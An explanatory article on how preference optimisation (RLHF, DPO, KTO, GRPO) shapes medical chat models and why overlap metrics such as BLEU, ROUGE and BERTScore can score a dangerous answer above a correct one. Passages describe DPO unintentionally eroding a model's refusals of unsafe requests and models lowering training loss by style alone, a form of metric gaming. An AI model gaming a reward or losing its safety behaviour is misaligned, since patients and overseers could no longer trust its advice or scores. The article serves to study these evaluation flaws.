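# Evaluating preference-tuned medical chat models beyond overlap metrics

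## Medical chat models and what a good answer has to do

A medical chat model is a large language model that answers health questions in conversation. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. General assistants such as ChatGPT act as medical chat models whenever someone asks them about a symptom. Researchers have also built specialised models by training general ones further on medical text.

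Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Health is also the most common subject in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which studies ChatGPT conversations volunteered by people in the United States, and accounts for about one conversation in ten.

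Clinicians ask different questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI clinical information service. The service had 703,265 monthly active users by June 2026. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, nearly 40% of responding physicians used AI to summarize research and standards of care. Physicians can check such summaries against their training and experience, but most patients cannot. Most research on preference-tuned medical models concerns answers to patients.

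An exchange can be single-turn, with one question and one answer, or multi-turn, with follow-ups on either side. *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares two replies to a patient who writes only "I have a stomachache." The ChatGPT of the time answered at once with a list: rest, a warm compress, over-the-counter medicines, and a doctor if the pain persisted. The advice was reasonable but would have suited almost anyone with a stomachache. A human doctor asked where it hurt, how badly and for how long, then about vomiting and fever, then about dinner the night before. The patient had eaten crayfish, and the doctor suggested acute gastroenteritis.

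Longer exchanges also give a model more chances to make mistakes. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 238 real patient conversations and found that the rate of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn.

### The training sequence

Developers usually build these models in three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of general text. LLaMA, the Meta model on which several early medical models are based, was trained on a trillion tokens. A model learns most of its medical knowledge at this stage, before developers train it on consultations.

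The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. *ChatDoctor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) first trained LLaMA on 52,000 general instructions with answers, so that it could hold a conversation, and then on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. The second round took three hours on six graphics processors. For each patient's message, training raised the probability of the words the doctor had written. SFT has no way to mark one doctor's reply as better than another's, so if the doctors are brisk, the model learns to be brisk.

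The third stage, preference optimisation, introduces a comparison between answers. The training data usually consist of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely and the rejected kind less likely. Algorithms that do this include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

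What a model learns from preference tuning depends on who or what chose the preferred answers, and this varies widely. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *IIMedGPT*, had medical postgraduates and clinical doctors annotate model-written dialogues, with a medical expert to settle disagreements. For HuatuoGPT, language models scored the answers on correctness, richness, logical consistency and diagnostic ability. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, had a language model rewrite doctors' replies in a soothing voice, then treated every rewrite as the preferred answer and every original as the rejected one. This rule always favours the gentler version, and no annotator judges the individual pairs.

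### Doctors' replies as training text and as yardstick

The doctor-patient text in much of this work comes from HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, two consultation websites where doctors answer patients' written questions. *MedDialog*, a large public collection from the two sites, holds 257,454 English consultations and exactly twice as many utterances, half from patients and half from doctors, so the average consultation is one question and one reply.

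Li and colleagues built the ChatDoctor training set from HealthCareMagic conversations and took about 10,000 more from iCliniq for testing. To clean the training data, they automatically filtered out very short conversations, most of which answered nothing of practical use, and manually removed replies that contained errors. Researchers still use both sources. Tsai and Chen trained on rewritten HealthCareMagic exchanges and tested on iCliniq, and *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, includes one in which the model must generate the HealthCareMagic doctor's reply.

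In a test of this kind, the doctor's reply is the reference answer, and a program compares the model's answer with it. Li and colleagues called the iCliniq replies "ground truth" and reported that ChatDoctor's answers resembled them more closely than ChatGPT's. This result measures only resemblance, and a model trained on doctors' replies from one website ought to sound like the doctors at another, whatever the quality of its advice.

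There are good reasons to doubt that quality. Zhang and colleagues, who developed HuatuoGPT, describe doctors' online replies as informal, concise and sometimes incoherent, which they attribute to lack of time. In their stomachache example, the doctor has just been told about crayfish but warns about the bacteria in snail noodles. Munnangi and Savage collected fully answered threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified professionals answer the public. Patient messages in these threads averaged 142 tokens, and physician answers averaged 70. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), the researchers told two models to stay within 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer in their source, but the models still wrote more on average than the physicians had.

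In an example from Tsai and Chen, a patient whose eardrum ruptured seven years ago has pain and some hearing loss in the right ear. Doctors have said that the eardrum healed with a lot of scarring, and the patient asks why it still hurts. The online doctor replies that a ruptured eardrum heals as cut skin does and that this patient had a perforation, but does not answer the question. A reply in the empathetic style Tsai and Chen wanted acknowledges the worry, names scar tissue as a possible cause and suggests an examination. It also proposes that "we take a closer look at your ears", which a chat model cannot do.

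In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. Each question received three answers from different doctors: one written from scratch, one made by editing a draft from GPT-4o (a 2024 OpenAI model), and one made by instructing the model to revise its draft. Other doctors from the group then rated the answers without knowing how each was written. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, against 335 and 352 for the other two kinds, and the raters scored them lower on accuracy, completeness and freedom from harm. Raters rarely judged any answer harmful, but they did so 14 times for answers written from scratch, against 7 and 5 times for the other two kinds.

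Those doctors were experienced surgeons who each performed at least ten cataract operations a week. They knew the right answers, but they spent an average of 52 seconds typing each one and wrote down only part of what they knew. In the direct-editing condition they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, so the comparison is close to one between surgeons and GPT-4o. Longer answers are not necessarily better, though. When the surgeons did edit, they mostly cut, and several said that patients want a short, definite reply.

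A reference answer is a text that someone has chosen to measure against, and it can also be a good answer, meaning one that serves the patient. A team of doctors curated the reference answers behind *CQA-Eval*, and *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) used answers that clinicians had written with the patient's hospital notes in front of them. A reply scraped from a consultation website comes with no such assurance of quality.

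### The qualities of a clinical answer

A medical answer can be good in some ways and poor in others, and researchers who ask physicians to grade answers usually have them rate each quality separately. The grading schemes differ in wording but overlap heavily, and together they cover seven qualities.

- The facts are correct. One GPT-4o draft in the cataract study assured patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. A surgeon corrected it: for some steps, needles are standard.
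- Nothing essential is missing. To the question whether a patient should take blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, one doctor wrote only that the patient should follow the doctor's instructions carefully. There is no false statement in that, and no answer either.
- The advice does no harm. "You can resume your daily activities", another doctor told a patient asking about rest after surgery, and the raters marked the answer as potentially harmful. A colleague in the same study would forbid swimming for a month.
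- The urgency is right. Errors run in both directions here. In the grading scheme of Munnangi and Savage, an answer scores zero if it is dangerously relaxed compared with the physician's, and also if it sends someone to emergency care without need.
- The model asks when it lacks information. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a review of four chatbots, failure to take a history was the most common fault.
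- The answer fits its reader. One of the cataract surgeons pointed out that a rural patient may swim in a borewell and a city patient in a pool, so that advice about swimming ought to differ. Age and education matter too.
- The tone suits someone who may be frightened. This is the quality that Tsai and Chen trained for.

The seven qualities differ in importance. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the IIMedGPT annotators ranked safety first, then professionalism, which includes seeking out missing details, and last fluency, which includes plain language and friendliness. An answer can also do well on one quality and poorly on another. Poor writing was the least common fault in the four-chatbot review, so a reader who judged those answers by their prose would have missed most of their faults. An extra paragraph of warnings can make an answer more complete but harder for a worried patient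 to use.

Even with all seven in place, one question can have many good answers, some of which differ only in wording. In a case from Soni and Demner-Fushman, a relative asks whether the antibiotics given to an 88-year-old woman in hospital after a head injury were necessary. The clinician's five-sentence reference answer covers the low oxygen levels, the chest x-ray, the pneumonia, the intravenous treatment and the recovery, and concludes that the antibiotics were necessary. "Yes, she was developing pneumonia, and the antibiotics treated it" would answer the relative just as accurately in far fewer words.

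Some of the variation among acceptable answers is in the medical advice itself. One surgeon in the cataract study did not correct a draft that allowed patients to wash their hair after a week because it was "not completely wrong", though he advises waiting two weeks. Another said that some surgeons want to see the patient the day after the operation and others the following week. A test with a single reference answer takes one surgeon's practice as the standard and counts other surgeons' practices as departures from it.

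### What a score has to track

A score for medical answers is useful only if it rises when these qualities improve and falls when they decline. It should not change with irrelevant features, such as length or the choice between synonyms. No score does this perfectly, so evaluators need to know which qualities a given score tracks and how closely.

Preference optimisation makes the problem worse because it can deliberately train a model away from the reference answers. Tsai and Chen's training pairs use the original doctor's reply as the rejected answer, but one of their tests uses doctors' original replies as the reference. A model that learned well from these pairs would tend to write less like those doctors, so its overlap score could fall. The score could also fall if the model had begun to invent facts, and readers can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

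Researchers score answers in five main ways. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, while BERTScore, a related metric, compares numerical representations of meaning. In human evaluation, physicians or patients rate answers or choose the better of two. A rubric lists criteria, each with points, that an answer to a particular question should or should not meet. A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person. Consultation tests run a whole conversation with a simulated or real patient, so they can check whether the model asks about relevant details the patient hasn't mentioned.

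## How preference optimisation changes a model after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a doctor's words by reducing a quantity known as the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | question, reply so far)

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over every token of the reply. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of the doctor's words lowers the combined probability of the alternatives, and the loss does not distinguish among them. Suppose the reference answer tells a cataract patient to wait two weeks before washing their hair. The loss treats "one week", which another surgeon would accept, the same as "tonight", which could endanger the eye. The training data contain no bad answers, so they do not show which departures from the reference are worse.

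In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a small model could improve through imitation alone. They used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria for each one. GPT-5.1 wrote 9,000 answers to 3,000 of the questions with access to the criteria, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these answers. The model's score on the same 3,000 questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, mostly during the first pass through the data. Its score on 2,000 questions kept out of training fluctuated without lasting improvement. This shows that a model can get better at reproducing good answers without getting better at new questions. The pilot tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot show that the lack of bad examples caused this result.

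### RLHF: a reward model and a penalty

RLHF makes use of the fact that people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. In the standard procedure, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model generates two answers to each prompt, and a person picks one. A second model, the reward model, then learns from those choices to score answers.

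The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, its chance is 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. The reward model can therefore learn which of two poor answers is less poor without learning that both are poor.

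In the last stage the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

maximise: average r(answer) − β × KL(P, P₀)

P is the model in training and P₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far P has moved from P₀, as the average of log(P/P₀) over answers that P generates. The number β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and a model trained to maximise reward without the penalty can collapse into producing a few high-scoring answers. If SFT has taught the starting model to write like doctors on a website, the penalty also limits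 drift from their wording but does not prevent it.

Bhujel (2026) followed this sequence in *PrivMedChat* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta. Bhujel also added noise at each training stage to make it harder to tell from the finished model whether a particular patient's conversation was in the data.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

RLHF is slow and can be unstable, because the model must keep writing new answers during training and several large models must run together. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to reach the same objective from a fixed set of preference pairs. They began with a known result. For any reward function, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective gives each answer the probability

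P(answer) = P₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since that would mean summing over every possible answer. The equation can, however, be turned round to give the reward:

r(answer) = β log(P(answer)/P₀(answer)) + β log Z

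Z depends on the question alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the subtraction Z disappears. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two answers under the two copies of the model:

loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred − log-ratio of rejected])

The log-ratio of an answer is log(P/P₀). It is positive if the answer has become more likely since the start, negative if less likely, and zero if its probability is the same.

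For a given β, the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. At the start the two copies are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is one half and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training moves the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −3. The gap is 5, the scaled margin is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. A model that ended at −1 and −6 would have the same gap and the same loss, even though the preferred answer had become less likely than it was at the start.

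| | Preferred log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Scaled margin | Loss | Probability of preferred answer, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| Model A | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 7.4 times as high |
| Model B | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.37 times as high |

DPO can give the same score to a model that produces the preferred answer more often than before and to one that produces it less often but has reduced the rejected answer's frequency even more.

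β affects how far a model has to move. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) used a β of 0.3 in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*. At that setting, a gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.201, and a gap of about 1.7 gives 0.474. With a small β, the model must separate the two answers much more widely to reach the same loss, so it tends to move further from its starting point.

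Training also weights each pair by how badly the model still orders it. Every pair starts with a weight of one half (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). The weight drops to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and pairs that the model orders wrongly have weights above one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

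Many training runs have the same result as Model B's. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the preference loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test questions, so it is not limited to the training examples. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes it to the form of the loss, which constrains the relative probabilities of the two answers but not their absolute probabilities.

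Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In their simplest experiments, a model answers a single prompt with a single token. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of that exact "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely. When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

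The same thing can happen with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the drop to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers the probability of "No", because the model represents them in nearly the same way, and raises the probability of whatever is represented in the opposite direction. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers from the training data prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Research summarised in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related "squeezing effect", in which DPO shifts probability from almost all answers to the one that was already most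 likely.

Displacement complicates any comparison with reference answers. A DPO-trained model may write less like the doctor, even on its own training questions and even when the doctor's reply is the preferred answer in every pair. A paraphrase and a contradiction could both lower the overlap score. A log-ratio of −1 spread over a 100-token reply is a drop of about 1% per token, which would hardly change the wording, but larger shifts could change it a good deal.

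The two answers in a medical preference pair can be very similar. Liu and colleagues used the plan in each patient's hospital record as the preferred answer and the SFT model's own output as the rejected one. Their training set included 300 cases in which the SFT model had already got the treatment strategy and the drug regimen right. In those cases, much of the difference between the two answers is phrasing. After DPO, the share of the model's initial diagnoses that matched at least part of the record fell by more than half. They suspect noisy or ambiguous supervision, and displacement is another plausible cause.

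The mix of comparisons in the training data can also cause DPO to make a model worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a constructed example with three answers, which have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model too simple to adjust their probabilities independently. Under one mix of comparisons, DPO made the best answer the least likely, and the average reward fell from 1.0 to about 0.9. With equal numbers of each comparison, the average rose to 1.17. Every label was correct in both cases. A medical training set with many pairs about tone and few about dosage might cause the same kind of problem.

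### KTO and GRPO: learning without pairs

Clinics may find it easier to collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers than to collect comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, works from labels of this kind. The name refers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Each answer has its own value:

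value of a desirable answer = σ(β × (log-ratio − z))

value of an undesirable answer = σ(β × (z − log-ratio))

In the standard setting the loss for each answer is one minus its value. The reference point z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. If the model raises the probability of good answers through a crude change that affects everything it writes, z rises too, which cancels the gain.

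KTO gives Models A and B slightly different losses. With β at 0.1 and z at zero, each answer starts with a loss of 0.5. The preferred answer's loss falls to 0.450 in Model A and rises to 0.525 in Model B, because Model B has become less likely to give that answer. Model B's lower loss on the rejected answer nearly offsets this, so the totals are 0.876 for Model A and 0.879 for Model B. At this setting, KTO offers little protection against displacement. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the log-ratios of good and bad answers both fall if training proceeds in steps that are too large.

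The method works well even when desirable and undesirable examples are imbalanced. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples, increased the weight of the rest, and still got better results than with DPO. They also suggest giving undesirable answers extra weight in tasks where avoiding harm matters most, as it often does in medicine. Examples with extreme log-ratios have almost no influence on training, which limits the damage from wrong labels but may also leave the model undertrained on difficult cases it needs to learn.

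When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped SFT, DPO made answers much longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO kept the average length roughly the same.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. PPO normally needs an additional large model to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a cheaper substitute: sample a group of answers to the same question and use their average reward as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage,

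advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and training reinforces answers with positive advantages and suppresses those with negative ones. A KL penalty again holds the model near a reference copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves memory but often needs many more samples per prompt; the DeepSeekMath researchers drew 64.

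Liu and colleagues applied GRPO to infertility treatment. Their reward gave 0.3 points each for the right treatment strategy and ovarian stimulation regimen, and 0.2 each for the right type of infertility and starting dose. A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned the full 0.2, and one within 50 earned half. If four sampled answers score 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

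The model also had to explain its decisions, but the reward did not score the explanation. A clear explanation and a muddled one therefore receive the same advantage if the four decisions are equally good, and training reinforces a muddled explanation along with the right decisions it accompanies. The initial diagnosis was not scored either, because the diagnosis consisted of long sentences that the researchers could not score as a simple field. Other developers base the reward on a rubric, which can cover more of the answer.

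GRPO and PPO train the model on answers it has just written. DPO, as most developers use it, trains the model on pairs of answers fixed in advance, which may contain mistakes the model no longer makes or styles it would never have used.

### Where medical preference pairs come from

The equations are the same whether a cardiologist or a script picked the preferred answer, so any medical judgement has to come from the pairs. The most direct way to get it is to ask physicians. Lyu and colleagues extracted 7,034 medical pairs from public collections of chatbot comparisons, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Three physicians then relabelled each pair. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians picked at random would agree about 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement among all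 three was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47. The physicians agreed with the original users less often, in 60% to 64% of cases. Training on public votes would therefore teach a model something about medical quality, but also a good deal about what lay users like.

Lyu and colleagues settled split cases by majority vote, so training does not distinguish a pair that divided the physicians from one on which they all agreed. Keeping every vote can still leave the majority's answer less likely than the minority's, as a theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues shows. If two physicians prefer answer A and one prefers B, DPO with a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by at most 2^10, or 1,024. B therefore stays ahead if it was more than 1,024 times as likely as A under the starting model. Two complete answers can easily differ by more than that, since ten tokens that are each twice as likely already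 produce this ratio.

For IIMedGPT, Zhang and colleagues collected preferences on 10,000 samples from the model's own training data and 5,000 from outside it. Annotators judged each part of a dialogue separately, and their instructions ranked safety above professionalism and fluency. Safety included admitting ignorance, which SFT on confident replies is unlikely to teach. However, the finished preference pairs do not include the reason an answer won, so DPO cannot give a pair more weight because the rejected answer was dangerous rather than merely less friendly.

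To avoid the expense of annotation by doctors, Bhujel treated the source of an answer as evidence of its quality. In PrivMedChat, the preferred answer is always the doctor's reply from the MedDialog collection of online consultations. The rejected answer comes from a general model instructed to respond as a non-expert, giving short, high-level guidance without a detailed differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms). Bhujel matched the lengths of the answers, discarded refusals and repetitive text, and removed pairs whose answers meant nearly the same thing. This produced between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs.

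These precautions prevent the reward model from simply learning that longer replies are better, but they don't establish that the doctor was right. The reward model can distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones by how specific they are, by their medical vocabulary or by the habits of doctors who type quickly on a consultation website. A doctor's reply that is specific but mistaken would still be labelled as preferred.

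Tsai and Chen did the opposite with similar material. They treated the doctor's original reply as the rejected answer and preferred a rewrite meant to soothe a particular emotion, such as fear or distrust. The same brief reply could therefore be preferred in one training set and rejected in the other. Training should push one model towards the doctor's wording and the other away from it, regardless of which model gives better advice.

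Language models can also label the preferences. *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of doing this on 4,000 examples from Chinese medical dialogues. Each example pairs the next reply in the original dialogue with one from ChatGPT. When asked directly which was better, GPT-4 tended to choose ChatGPT's reply, which usually answered the patient without asking any questions.

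They then drew a flowchart of an outpatient consultation, based on clinical guidelines, and turned it into rules. GPT-4 scored each reply from 0 to 2 on every rule. Steps taken out of order lost most of their weight, and the score also depended on how the conversation went afterwards. This method favoured the doctors' replies, which more often asked for information. After DPO on GPT-4's direct choices, the model elicited 6.6% of the important symptoms from simulated patients, down from 10.8% before preference tuning. After DPO on the flowchart labels, it elicited 24.1%.

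Dou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences differ markedly from physicians' preferences. Their evidence is somewhat indirect, since it compares GPT-4 with rules based on medical practice, and physicians might not have made the same choices. But GPT-4 did the scoring both when it chose directly and when it applied the rules, so changing the instructions was enough to reverse its preference. The details of the rules also mattered, because when the researchers weighted every rule equally and ignored later turns, the trained model performed about as it had with GPT-4's direct choices.

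In another method, GPT-4 planned each consultation and wrote a better reply when neither existing reply fitted the plan. Training on these rewritten replies alone reduced the DPO loss to 0.19, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4's direct choices. The model became far better at drawing out symptoms, but its answers to simple questions covered less of the content of the reference answers. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the style of the rewrites, which were full of questions to the patient and therefore easy to tell apart from the other replies. The model could reach a low loss by separating the two replies in each pair by style alone.

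The preferred reply in a pair may be correct, kinder, longer or merely written by a stronger model, or several of these at once. In Tsai and Chen's eardrum example, the doctor's reply has 29 words and the empathetic version has 83. A model trained on many such pairs could widen its margin by being more comforting or by writing more, and the loss would not be enough to tell which.

Evaluators need to know what a model's preference pairs rewarded, and to test for qualities they did not reward. Zhang and colleagues used the same three headings to annotate the preferences for IIMedGPT and to evaluate the finished model. A good result shows that the model learned what the annotators were asked to reward, but completeness was not among the listed requirements, so an answer could omit essential advice and still do well. A judge that also labelled the training preferences can miss faults in a similar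 way. GPT-4 would probably approve of the passive replies that its own labels had encouraged in Dou and colleagues' model. The simulated patients exposed the fault because they did not volunteer their symptoms and the model had stopped asking.

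## How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore score a medical answer

Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to test machine translation and ROUGE in 2004 to test automatic summaries. In both tasks a source text largely determines what a good output must contain, so two competent translators will use many of the same words. A patient's question constrains the answer much less. Both metrics are nonetheless common in medical research. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviewed 113 studies and found that 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU and 20 used BERTScore. Developers of chat models use these metrics too. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) lists MedicalGLM and SoulChat under BLEU and ROUGE, and MedAlpaca and BianQue under BERTScore.

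### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "See a doctor" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer:

pₙ = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the answer

Each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once, so a model gains nothing by repeating "doctor". The usual version, BLEU-4, combines the precisions for runs of one to four words:

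BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the answer. Without the penalty, a model could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

ROUGE-N began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the answer contains. Most medical papers now report F1, which combines recall and precision:

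F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The ROUGE-1 F1 score is twice the number of matching single words divided by the combined length of the two texts. ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

### A dangerous answer with a high score

Suppose a patient who takes ibuprofen reports black stools, a possible sign of stomach bleeding. The reference answer is "Stop taking ibuprofen and see a doctor today". Answer A is "Keep taking ibuprofen and see a doctor today". Answer B is "Take no more ibuprofen and get checked by a clinician this afternoon". Following answer A could make the bleeding worse, while answer B gives the same advice as the reference.

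| | Answer A (dangerous) | Answer B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | 8 | 12 |
| Words shared with the reference | 7 | 3 ("ibuprofen", "and", "a") |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 7/8 | 3/12 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 7/8 | 3/8 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.875 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.875 | 0.30 |
| Matching 2-grams | 6 of 7 | 1 of 11 |
| Matching 3-grams | 5 of 6 | 0 of 10 |
| Matching 4-grams | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
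| BLEU-4 | 0.84 | 0 |

For answer A, the four precisions multiply to one half, and the fourth root of one half is 0.84. For answer B, at least one precision is zero, so the product is zero. Researchers who score single answers often use a smoothed BLEU that replaces zeros with small values, but B would still score far below A.

The word that makes answer A dangerous is one of eight, so it lowers the ROUGE-1 score by one eighth. Writing "tonight" for "today" would lower it by the same amount. In a 100-word answer, reversing an instruction would lower the score by about one hundredth, as would writing 2,000 mg where the doctor wrote 200 mg.

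Neither BLEU nor ROUGE gives extra weight to clinically important words. If an answer otherwise matches the reference, leaving out "today" removes the urgency, while leaving out "a" doesn't change the advice. ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.93 in both cases. BLEU-4 is 0.87 without "today" but 0.61 without "a", because removing a word from the middle of a sentence breaks up more word sequences than removing one from either end.

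Answer B scores badly partly because there is only one reference. Suppose a second doctor had written "Take no more ibuprofen and visit a clinician this afternoon". If evaluators take the better of the two comparisons, B's ROUGE-1 F1 rises from 0.30 to 0.82. Answer A keeps its 0.875 because it still resembles the first reference. Adding references can therefore raise the scores of correct answers that use different words, but it doesn't lower the score of a dangerous answer that closely resembles a reference.

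### The effect of length

Length alone can also change the ranking. If a model repeats the reference and adds "Call an ambulance if you vomit blood", recall stays at 1 but precision falls to 8/15. ROUGE-1 F1 is then 0.70 and BLEU-4 is 0.48. Both are well below the scores of the answer that tells the patient to keep taking ibuprofen, even though the longer answer is the safest.

Length strongly affects chat models' scores because they often write several times as much as the doctors whose replies serve as references. If the reference has 70 words and the answer has 270, ROUGE-1 F1 cannot exceed 0.41, even if the answer includes every word of the reference. Adding words can raise ROUGE recall but never lower it, so reporting recall favours long answers, whereas reporting F1 or BLEU favours answers about as long as the reference.

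*Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects by making controlled changes to reports on scans of the lower spine. Adding standard headings and duplicated sentences lowered BLEU by 12.6% without changing the clinical content. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 14.2%.

### BERTScore: comparing word meanings

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) aims to fix the low scores that overlap metrics can give to paraphrases. For example, given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second candidate means the same thing as the reference.

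BERTScore uses a language model, originally BERT, to turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "cold" has different vectors in "a cold compress" and "I have a cold". The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text:

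recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest similarity to any token in the answer

precision = average, over the answer's tokens, of the highest similarity to any token in the reference

F1 combines the two as before. In the ibuprofen example, "doctor" can now be matched with "clinician" and "today" with "afternoon", so answer B gets credit for words that BLEU and ROUGE ignore. But seven of the reference's eight words still appear in answer A, in almost the same context, and each has a similarity close to 1. Even if "stop" matched nothing, recall would be about 0.875. Answer A would probably still score higher than answer B, whose matches are mostly approximate.

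Tests on medical text show the same pattern. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model introduce either a clinically dangerous error or a harmless change into chest X-ray reports, and clinicians checked the results. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Reports with a dangerous error | Reports with a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
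| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |

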